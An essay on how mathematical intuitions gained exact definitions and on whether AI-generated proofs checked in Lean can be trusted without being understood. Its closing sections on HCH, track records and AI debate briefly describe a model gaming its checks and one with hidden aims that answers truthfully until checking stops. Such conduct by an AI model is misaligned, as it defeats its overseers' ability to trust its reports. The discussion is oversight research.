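In practice, people nearly always multiplied $\delta$ by a smooth function $\varphi$ and integrated, which gave $\varphi(0)$. Between 1945 and 1950 the French mathematician Laurent Schwartz turned this use into a definition of new objects he called *distributions*. A distribution is a rule that takes a *test function*, meaning a smooth function that is zero outside some bounded interval, and returns a number. The rule must respect addition and be continuous in a suitable sense. The delta function is the rule that takes $\varphi$ to $\varphi(0)$. An ordinary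 function $g$ also gives a rule, which takes $\varphi$ to $\int g\varphi\,dx$.

Distributions also need derivatives. If $g$ is smooth, integration by parts gives

$$\int g'\varphi\,dx=-\int g\,\varphi'\,dx,$$

because $\varphi$ is zero far away on both sides. The right-hand side makes sense even if $g$ has a jump, so Schwartz used it to define the derivative of any distribution. For the step function,

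$$H'(\varphi)=-\int_0^\infty\varphi'(x)\,dx=\varphi(0)=\delta(\varphi).$$

In Schwartz's theory, the delta function is the derivative of the step function, as its users had assumed. According to Lützen (1979), problems in the tradition that Heaviside inspired strongly influenced the theory.

The definition keeps almost everything people had used the delta function for, but it doesn't let them multiply distributions freely. The step function $H$ takes only the values 0 and 1, so $H^2=H$. Differentiating both sides by the usual rules gives $2H\delta=\delta$, so $H\delta$ should be half of $\delta$. But $H^3=H$ as well, which gives $3H^2\delta=\delta$, and since $H^2=H$, $H\delta$ should also be a third of $\delta$. No multiplication of distributions can therefore keep all the usual rules.

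Robinson's numbers provide an alternative. If $h$ is a positive infinitesimal, then

$$\frac1\pi\cdot\frac{h}{x^2+h^2}$$

is a genuine function with an area of 1, almost all of it infinitely close to $x=0$. Cauchy had used an infinitesimal delta function in 1827, according to *Who Gave you the Cauchy-Weierstrass Tale?* (2011), another work that Katz co-wrote.

### Ramanujan's mock theta functions

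Theta functions are infinite sums with a surprising symmetry. For example, let

$$\theta(t)=1+2e^{-\pi t}+2e^{-4\pi t}+2e^{-9\pi t}+\dots$$

The theta function satisfies $\theta(1/t)=\sqrt t\,\theta(t)$ for every positive $t$. Adding up $\theta(0.01)$ directly takes dozens of terms, but by this symmetry it equals $10\,\theta(100)$, which is 10 to more than a hundred decimal places.

Early in 1920, three months before he died, the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote to G. H. Hardy in Cambridge that he had discovered what he called "mock" theta functions. He sent 17 examples, including

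$$f(q)=1+\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{1}{(1+q)(1+q^2)\cdots(1+q^n)}\right)^{2}q^{n^2}.$$

He had noticed that these functions behave like theta functions near certain points of the circle $|q|=1$, where both become infinite. As $q$ approaches $-1$, $f(q)$ tends to minus infinity, while a function $b(q)$ made from ordinary theta functions tends to plus infinity. At $q=-0.998$ each is about $6\times10^{90}$ in size, yet their sum is about 3.99. The limit is exactly 4, by a formula that Folsom proved with two colleagues and gives in *Asymptotics and Ramanujan's mock theta functions*.

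Near $q=i$, however, one has to subtract $b$ instead of adding it. Ramanujan thought that no single theta function works for a mock theta function at every point, so different points need different ones. This describes how mock theta functions behave, but gives little idea of how to find more of them or prove things about them. Zwegers (2002), in *Mock Theta Functions*, calls the pages in which Ramanujan explained himself "very obscure".

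Other mathematicians learned a lot from the examples alone. In the 1930s G. N. Watson proved most of what Ramanujan had claimed about them. He also found formulas showing that some of them have the symmetry of a theta function except for an extra integral, but he could not find similar formulas for the others. In 1987 the physicist Freeman Dyson said that working out where these functions fit in mathematics was still a challenge for the future.

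Sander Zwegers, a doctoral student at Utrecht, took up the problem after Don Zagier asked him how mock theta functions fit into the theory of modular forms, the wider family to which theta functions belong. His solution was to add something to each function. Suppose that the exchange of $t$ and $1/t$, with suitable scaling, turns a mock theta function $M$ into $M+E$, where $E$ is the unwanted extra. If another function $R$ turns into $R-E$, then

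$$M+R\;\longrightarrow\;(M+E)+(R-E)=M+R ,$$

and the sum has the full symmetry. This would be pointless if $R$ were just $-M$, since the sum would be zero. Zwegers found an $R$ that is much simpler than $M$ and comes from an ordinary theta function. But his $R$ is not *holomorphic*, which roughly means that nobody can write it as a power series in $q$. Ramanujan's examples are all power series, so someone who looked for the missing piece among such series would not have found it.

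Zagier turned this structure into a general definition in 2007. A mock theta function is, up to a power of $q$, the power-series part of such a completed function, whose other part comes from a simple kind of theta function. Bringmann and Rolen (2014), in *Radial limits of mock theta functions*, compare this definition with Ramanujan's description, and the two look nothing alike. Ramanujan started from how the functions grow near the circle, and the modern definition doesn't mention this growth.

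Zagier's definition covers all of Ramanujan's original examples but differs somewhat from the description Ramanujan gave with them. Robert Rhoades showed in 2013 that the two definitions are not equivalent in general. The mathematician Bruce Berndt had pointed out that nobody had proved that Ramanujan's examples met Ramanujan's own conditions. *Ramanujan's mock theta functions* (2013), by Michael Griffin, Ken Ono and Larry Rolen, supplied the proof using Zwegers's work.

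Mathematicians accept the difference because the new concept is fruitful. *Transcendental formulas for the coefficients of Ramanujan's mock theta functions* (Andersen and Anderson, 2025) proves exact formulas for the coefficients of all 17 functions. Other researchers have used the theory to study black holes.

### Polyhedra and computation

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that a solid with $V$ corners, $E$ edges and $F$ faces satisfies $V-E+F=2$. For a cube, $8-12+6=2$. Cauchy later offered a proof that involves removing one face and stretching the rest flat. But the formula fails for a square picture frame with mitred corners, where $16-32+16=0$.

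The philosopher Imre Lakatos told this story in *Proofs and Refutations* as a discussion in an imaginary classroom, which tidies up the real history. Some pupils insist that the frame isn't a real polyhedron. Others look for the step where the proof fails, and find that a frame with one face missing can't be stretched flat. This suggests that what matters is how the surface joins up. In the 1890s Henri Poincaré developed the general theory, in which a surface with $g$ holes through it satisfies

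$$V-E+F=2-2g ,$$

as long as no single face has a hole in it. The frame has $g=1$, so it is no longer an exception. The theory leaves out much of what "polyhedron" used to mean, because the faces don't have to be flat or the edges straight.

People followed step-by-step procedures for thousands of years without defining what a procedure is. They didn't need a definition, because writing a procedure down is enough to show that it exists. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given formula of logic is valid. To prove that no such procedure exists, someone would have to define exactly what counts as a procedure.

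In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing defined calculation by analysing a clerk who works on squared paper. The clerk can see only a few squares at once, distinguish only so many symbols, and be in only so many states of mind. Turing described a simple machine with the same limits, which reads a symbol, writes another, moves one square and changes its state according to a fixed table. He proved that no such machine can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable, as Hilbert and Ackermann wanted. The American logician Alonzo Church had just reached the same conclusion using a very different definition of calculation, and Turing proved that the two definitions cover the same calculations.

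Nobody can prove in the usual way that these definitions match the informal idea, because a proof needs exact concepts on both sides. The reasons for accepting the match are that several definitions turned out to agree, nobody has found a convincing counterexample, and Turing's analysis of the clerk is persuasive in itself. It convinced Kurt Gödel, who had rejected Church's proposal. In 2008 Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich derived the match from axioms about step-by-step procedures, but a sceptic can still ask whether the axioms describe every such procedure.

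Turing's definition of computation sets no time limit. A machine that compares every route through 60 cities counts as computing the shortest one, even though it would take longer than the age of the universe to finish. In the 1960s, computer scientists introduced a narrower concept of practical computation, which they still use alongside Turing's.

### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

Algebraic geometers study the shapes that polynomial equations define. In the decades around 1900, Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques classified the surfaces among these shapes. De Toffoli and Fontanari call this classification a historic breakthrough in *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry*. Castelnuovo, Enriques and their colleagues relied heavily on geometric intuition, which served them less well as their subject became more complicated.

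Enriques liked to reason about curves "infinitely close" to a given curve. In 1904 he used them in a proof that a surface contains a continuous family of curves of a certain size. Critics objected that a curve can have infinitely close neighbours without belonging to any such family. A simpler example shows the problem. The plane $z=0$ and the curved sheet $z=y^2$ meet only along the line $y=0$. But if $t$ is an infinitesimal whose square is exactly zero, a point in the plane at distance $t$ from the line satisfies both equations, although no ordinary point off the line does.

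In the 1950s and 1960s Alexander Grothendieck made infinitesimals of this kind exact as part of his theory of schemes. They also give the slope of $x^2$ very neatly. Since

$$(x+t)^2=x^2+2xt ,$$

the slope is simply the number multiplying $t$. These are not Robinson's infinitesimals, whose squares are tiny but not zero.

Enriques tried again in 1936 and called his new argument "fully rigorous". Castelnuovo, who edited his last book, said that it had many gaps. Mumford (2011) translated the paper in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest* and judged it more kindly, concluding that Enriques had the right ideas but no precise definitions, and was about as rigorous as Leibniz. With Grothendieck's tools, the proof needs relatively few additions. Poincaré had already proved the theorem by other means in 1910, so its truth was never in much doubt.

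Some results of Enriques's colleague Francesco Severi had no such support. In 1946 he published a supposed proof that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. Wolf Barth later constructed a degree-six surface with 65. According to the encyclopedia article *Italian school of algebraic geometry*, Severi did not accept that his arguments were inadequate, and by the 1940s mathematicians elsewhere had begun to doubt the foundations of the school's work.

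Severi did not obviously trust intuition more than Leibniz did. But people who used early calculus could constantly test it against numerical examples and the motions of the planets. Severi's claim about every surface of degree six was harder to test, because it is very hard to build such a surface with many nodes.

### The intuitions nobody remembers

| Idea | In use from | Exact definition | Wait | What the definition leaves out |
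|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes by infinitesimals | 1684, Leibniz's first paper on calculus | Limits, by about 1860 | About 175 years | Infinitesimals themselves |
| Infinitesimals as numbers | 1684 | Hyperreals, 1961 | 277 years | Any way of writing the whole system down explicitly |
| Delta function | 1890s | Distributions, 1945–50 | About 50 years | A general way to multiply |
| Mock theta functions | 1920 | Zwegers's structure, 2002; Zagier's definition, 2007 | 82 to 87 years | Growth near the circle |
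| Polyhedron formula | 1750 | Poincaré's theory, 1890s | About 145 years | Flat faces and straight edges |
| Computation | Antiquity; Hilbert and Ackermann's question, 1928 | Turing machines, 1936 | 8 years from the question | Time and memory |
| Infinitely close curves | 1904 | Schemes, around 1960 | About 55 years | Much of the visual picture |

Almost every idea in this table succeeded, so the table could give readers too much confidence in ideas that nobody can define. Suppose 200 mathematicians have strong hunches they can't make precise, and ten of the hunches eventually lead to good theories (these numbers are invented). Historians will write about the ten, and their accounts will read much the same whether the other 190 failed or never existed. Even Ramanujan was sometimes wrong, as in some of his early claims about prime numbers.

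The failed intuitions that people remember are mostly those whose refutation was interesting. In 1806 André-Marie Ampère thought he had proved that a continuous curve has a definite slope except at isolated points, which seems obvious when you draw curves, but in 1872 Weierstrass presented a continuous curve with no slope anywhere. Lord Kelvin's idea that atoms are knotted vortices in an invisible fluid was also wrong, but it is still well known, partly because it led his friend Peter Guthrie Tait to start classifying knots.

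The table also omits ideas that still lack an exact definition, so it probably understates how long such definitions take. Since 1948 physicists have made very accurate predictions with Richard Feynman's path integral, which adds up contributions from every path a particle could take, but mathematicians have defined it exactly only in special cases. In 1957 Jacques Tits noticed patterns in geometry that would make sense if there were a field, a kind of number system, with only one element. The usual definition of a field requires at least two elements, and mathematicians have since proposed several alternatives without agreeing on one.

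## Whether a result can be trusted without being understood

Physicists trust Feynman's path integral because its predictions keep coming out right, although nobody can define it in general. Mathematicians had the opposite problem in 2026, when AI models produced proofs that other programs could confirm step by step, but hardly anyone could say why the theorems were true.

### How Lean checks a proof

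A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Most of the machine proofs of 2026 used Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of the program, called the kernel, does the checking. In Lean, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel confirms that every such function takes and returns what it should, down to the axioms.

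For example, the sum of two even numbers is even. If one number is $r+r$ and the other is $s+s$, we need to show that their sum is $(r+s)+(r+s)$. Most people see this at once, but a proof from the basic rules of addition takes five steps:

$$\begin{aligned}(r+r)+(s+s)&=r+(r+(s+s))\\&=r+((r+s)+s)\\&=r+((s+r)+s)\\&=r+(s+(r+s))\\&=(r+s)+(r+s).\end{aligned}$$

One step swaps $r$ and $s$, and the other four only move brackets. People who use Lean rarely write such steps out. They call a *tactic*, a program that searches for the steps, and the kernel then checks them. A bug in the tactic can't make a false proof pass, because the kernel rejects any wrong step, whatever its source. For the same reason, mathematicians can accept a Lean proof from a language model they wouldn't otherwise trust.

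### What people still have to check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean code that he had produced with Claude. He said the code proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, which is closely related to how the primes are distributed. A day later *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its large shared mathematics library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. The communities had checked that the formal statement was right, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted it.

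People have to check the statement themselves, because no program can tell whether a formula means what mathematicians intended. Fortunately it is short. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12 .$$

The condition $s\neq1$ is there because functions in Lean must have a value everywhere. The zeta function is infinite at 1, so Mathlib assigns it a value there by convention. Lean similarly defines 1 divided by 0 as 0. A reader who doesn't know these conventions could misread a formal theorem, so somebody also has to check the definitions behind each symbol. Number theorists had vetted these definitions long before Alpöge used them.

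The axioms a proof depends on also matter, because Lean lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry", which assumes whatever the step was meant to prove. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists what the main theorems depend on and finds only Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran a second kernel, written by other people in a different programming language, and it accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Two of the other checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

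A mistake that survived all this would have to be in a widely used definition, in set theory, or in several separately written programs at once. That is much less likely than a mistake in a long paper read by three referees. Still, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

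### When the paper and the code differ

A Lean proof guarantees the theorem, but it does not guarantee a paper that claims to give the same proof in words. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a small example. Let $p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$. The theorem is that $p(x)$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$, and a faulty proof says that this is because

$$p(x)=(x-1)(x+1)^2 .$$

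The factorisation is wrong, because at $x=0$ the right-hand side is $-1$, while $p(0)$ is 1. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, a chatbot produced a valid proof using the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. The claimed result is that a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can develop infinite values in a finite time. One estimate in the written proof assumes control of four extra derivatives, while the nearest Lean theorem assumes control of five and so proves less. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and his co-authors do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach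 to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't show that a careful person would struggle with any particular paper.

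People can't easily compare the two versions by eye, because formal proofs are so long. Around 2000 the Dutch computer scientist Freek Wiedijk compared some formal proofs with the texts they came from and found that the formal files were about four times as large after compression. Machine-written proofs seem to be far longer. OpenAI has a proof of 1,147 pages about Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, and according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* the Lean version has around a million lines. That is about 870 lines of code for each page. The company Axiom Math turned a reference work of some 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines, as Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports, which is about 2,090 lines a page. If a printed page has 40 lines, each printed line became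 roughly 22 lines of code in one case and 52 in the other. (Lines and compressed files are different measures, so this is only a rough comparison with Wiedijk's figure.)

### Oranges and liquid vector spaces

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that nobody can pack equal spheres more densely than a greengrocer stacks oranges, which fills $\pi/\sqrt{18}$, or about 74%, of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. They showed that any denser packing would have to contain one of several thousand local arrangements, and used a computer to rule out each one. A journal gave the proof to twelve referees, who after years of work were 99% certain that it was right but could not check all the calculations.

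Hales then set out to produce a formal proof, which he and 21 colleagues finished in 2014. One part of the checking took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The formal proof removed the remaining doubt, and the team also corrected errors in the original and reorganised it to make it clearer. But the proof still relies on a computer to eliminate every alternative, and a mathematician who has read it can't say much more than that about why no packing does better.

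In *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, published in December 2020, the Fields medalist Peter Scholze challenged people to verify one of his proofs by computer. He and Dustin Clausen had proved a theorem about what they called liquid vector spaces, but the proof was so intricate that he wasn't entirely sure of it, and he suspected that few others had checked the details. A group led by Johan Commelin verified the hardest part in the proof assistant Lean within six months and finished the rest in July 2022.

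During this work, Commelin found that a simpler construction could replace a difficult theorem Scholze had relied on. Scholze said the work also helped him see that his proof succeeded because it turned a problem about real numbers into one about whole numbers, where the shapes involved were convex and so easier to handle.

The gain came from people taking the proof apart. Commelin's group wrote a plain-language plan, asked Scholze about steps they could not follow, and had to decide what each part was for. When a model formalises a proof, nobody has to do this. OpenAI's models took 17 hours to formalise their Navier–Stokes proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes mathematicians who believed the result because the code compiled but had learnt little from it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been very difficult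 to get any human understanding out of the proof.

### Thurston on what proofs are for

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of the answer. His example was the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 with a long computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof came from a wish to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

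He also listed many ways to think about the slope of a curve, including as a ratio of infinitesimals, as a rate of change and as what a powerful microscope would show. All of these fit the exact definition, but someone who knows only the definition will often get stuck where someone who also knows these other ways would not.

His best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years most people had left the field. He thought they left partly because his papers were hard to learn from, and partly because they believed he was about to solve what remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ways of thinking, and the field grew even though he left many proofs to others.

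That is one man's recollection of two fields, so it can't establish how mathematics progresses in general. It is also about what mathematicians want, and other people may want something else. An engineer who needs a fast algorithm can use one whose proof nobody understands. Even mathematicians can build on such results. According to mosregtoday.ru's *Математики рассказали о «странном положении» из-за решений ИИ*, the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's result on a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his work, although it was still unverified and he did not know whether anyone understood it.

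Official bodies have largely agreed with Thurston. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by a group of mathematicians who advise AI companies, restates the norm that authors should understand the arguments they publish. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

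On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that OpenAI revised 14 others and that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

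One of these is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those current methods find. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, could not read the paper without help from an AI model. The model had to piece together a reasonable statement of one component from claims scattered throughout the text. Writing the day after the release, Aaronson thought that almost none of the proofs were yet understood by anyone.

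More than half of the main results had no Lean version, so their readers must rely on the manuscripts alone. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, who later helped check the Riemann Hypothesis proof, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the unformalised proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

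Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that the company's advisory group confirmed the results, but this seems mistaken. In Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group says that its involvement was not an endorsement and that mathematicians still have to examine the work. By late November, specialists had found errors and corrected some papers, but most of the firm evidence that any of the results were right still came from Lean.

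The Yang–Mills proof shows how experts may divide such work in future. OpenAI asked five physicists to assess it before publication. They checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and said they were satisfied, but added that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

### Could explicit steps match Ramanujan?

Lean settles only questions that somebody has stated formally. For other questions, people who rely on an AI system would like a way to access all the knowledge it contains. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, proposed an imaginary arrangement for this called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). A person has limited time to answer a question, but she can send smaller questions to copies of herself, who can consult further copies in the same way.

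Christiano says that HCH *epistemically dominates* a computation if, roughly, nothing that we could reasonably say the computation believes would improve HCH's own answers. HCH is *universal* if it dominates every computation up to a certain size. In 2019 Alex Zhu asked whether it could dominate a theorem-prover that reasoned like Ramanujan, whose mock theta functions other mathematicians took more than eighty years to define. His doubt comes to roughly this:

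1. If HCH is universal, it knows everything that any computation of a suitable size knows.
2. A theorem-prover that reasons like Ramanujan could be such a computation.
3. HCH works only through explicit steps, in which people break a question into parts and answer them in words.
4. Explicit steps can verify Ramanujan's results, and mathematicians have now verified most of them.
5. But no mathematician since has reasoned as he did, so explicit steps probably can't reproduce his intuition.
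6. HCH would have to reproduce the intuition to know everything that the prover knows.
7. So HCH is probably not universal.

Zhu put this forward as a reason for scepticism and said that he might be wrong about step 6.

Step 5 is weaker than it looks. Later mathematicians had only Ramanujan's letters, papers and notebooks, while HCH would have the prover's entire program. One reply to Zhu was therefore that HCH could reverse-engineer the prover, work out how and why it succeeds, and then reason the same way. With enough copies, the people in HCH could carry out every operation of the program by hand and get its answers, but they would be like the player who looks up each move in a printed endgame table. They would still need an explanation of why the program succeeds, and they might have to invent new mathematics to find one.

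Reverse-engineering the prover could take too much computation. Christiano assumed that HCH could dominate any computation of size $N$ with a budget of $kN$, for some modest number $k$. If the prover takes $10^{12}$ steps and $k$ is 100, HCH needs $10^{14}$ steps. If the computation required grows with the square of $N$ instead, HCH needs $10^{24}$ steps, ten billion times as many. Nobody has shown which is closer to the truth. A more modest version of HCH could treat any program it failed to understand within its budget as suspect, but it would then have to reject some very good provers.

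Another reply was that people exaggerate Ramanujan's flashes of insight. In a well-known story, a friend read him a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The numbers of the houses to the left of a certain house add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan immediately dictated a continued fraction that gave every solution, for streets of any length. If the house is number $n$ out of $m$, the condition is

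$$\frac{n(n-1)}2=\frac{m(m+1)}2-\frac{n(n+1)}2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad (2m+1)^2-2(2n)^2=1 .$$

The second form is an example of Pell's equation, which mathematicians had long solved with continued fractions. Here the fractions approximate $\sqrt2$ and include 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408, the last of which gives $m=288$ and $n=204$. An experienced number theorist could spot the connection within a minute, and Ramanujan knew continued fractions better than almost anyone.

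The taxi story is similar. When G. H. Hardy visited Ramanujan in hospital and remarked that his cab had a dull number, 1729, Ramanujan answered that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways ($1^3+12^3$ and $9^3+10^3$). Bruce Berndt, who spent decades proving the more than 3,000 results in Ramanujan's notebooks, points out that Ramanujan had written this one down years before. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step and that nothing simply came to him.

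Even Berndt, who knows Ramanujan's notebooks better than anyone, can't tell from them what most of the steps were, because they contain mostly results with little or no proof. Some of Ramanujan's famous flashes of insight were clearly expert recognition built on a great deal of practice, but this is harder to say of the mock theta functions. The stories make him less of an exception among mathematicians, but they don't show that explicit steps can reproduce what any expert recognises at a glance.

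### Trust by track record

Christiano answered that HCH does not have to reproduce an intuition. It can rely on one simply because it works, as the baker's customers rely on her thumb. The difficulty begins when the source of the intuition also makes claims that nobody can check.

Suppose a source has made 100 claims that people could check, and all were right. The source may be reliable everywhere, reliable only where people can check, or right 90% of the time on everything. If we start with the invented probabilities in the second column, Bayes' rule gives those in the third.

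| Hypothesis | Before the checks | After 100 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right everywhere | 30% | 75% |
| Right only where people can check | 10% | 25% |
| Right 90% of the time | 60% | 0.004% |

The checks all but eliminate the careless source, which would pass all 100 with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. But the first two hypotheses both predict 100 correct answers, so their ratio stays at three to one, and a million more checks of the same kind would not change it. How far the result can be trusted therefore depends on how plausible the second hypothesis was at the start.

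A human expert is often unlikely to be right only where others can check. Ramanujan had no reason to be, and when later mathematicians tested the claims Hardy could not check, most of them held. Those tests are better evidence than ordinary checks because nobody could have made them when Ramanujan was working. People still go wrong where they get no feedback, as Ramanujan did with some early claims about primes, and as we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions for intuitive expertise. A dishonest expert might also build a good record to exploit it later.

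A machine gives us more reason to worry than an expert does. If developers reward it only for answers that pass their checks, training favours whatever passes, and nothing in the training favours being right about things they don't check. A system with aims of its own could also give true answers until people stopped checking. But researchers can examine a machine in ways they can't examine an expert. They can give the same question to a thousand copies, test it on claims it can't know they are able to check, or look for hidden knowledge in its activations.

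Published successes are an especially poor record of a model's reliability. OpenAI released 372 families of results after trying about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland has asked it to publish the failures as well. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often the model produced a convincing proof that turned out to be wrong. Nobody needs to know this to trust a single theorem with a Lean proof, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on how reliable its source is.

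### Arguments with an error nobody can find

Another way to get reliable answers from a source that knows more than its judge is to have a second source argue against it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. If a debater defends a false conclusion in 1,024 steps, its opponent can say which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten choices only one step is left, and the judge checks that.

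This works only if the opponent knows where the mistake is. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which they had met in trials of the method where people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. It must contain an error, but neither debater can find it. Suppose there are 100 steps and each looks 99% certain. The honest debater can only say that one of them must be wrong. If only one is wrong and he picks a step at random, he has a 1% chance of finding it, and the judge will probably see a good step.

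The judge can't reject an argument just because it is long, since some true conclusions need long arguments. She also can't assume that a debater who made up an argument knows where it fails. Someone can write 100 plausible steps without knowing which is false, so making such an argument may take much less work than refuting it.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different set of rules. One debater, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true and no longer has to find the error. The prover then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. In the example, the estimator could give each step 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the judge has good reason to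 doubt the conclusion. To win, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which she can't reliably do if she doesn't know where the error is either.

An honest debater can provably win under these rules with about as much computing as his opponent, but the proof assumes that arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion much. A long chain in which every step is essential is not stable. With 100 steps, raising the estimator's probability for each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that all are right from about 37% to about 90%, and few people can tell 99% confidence from 99.9%. An average of 100 measurements is stable, since changing each by 0.009 changes the average by only 0.009. The method therefore suits questions with many separate pieces of evidence better than mathematical proofs.

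The proofs of 2026 suggest that mathematics could avoid this problem by requiring the debater to write the argument in Lean. Lean's kernel checks every step, so nobody has to guess where an error might be, and an argument with an error won't compile. A model may replace a bad argument with a good one while translating it, without any indication that it has done so, as in the example with $p(x)$, but a judge who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can accept that. Claims about whether a drug is safe or a company will fail usually have no formal statement for the kernel to check, so the judge still has to decide how far to trust an argument she can't follow.
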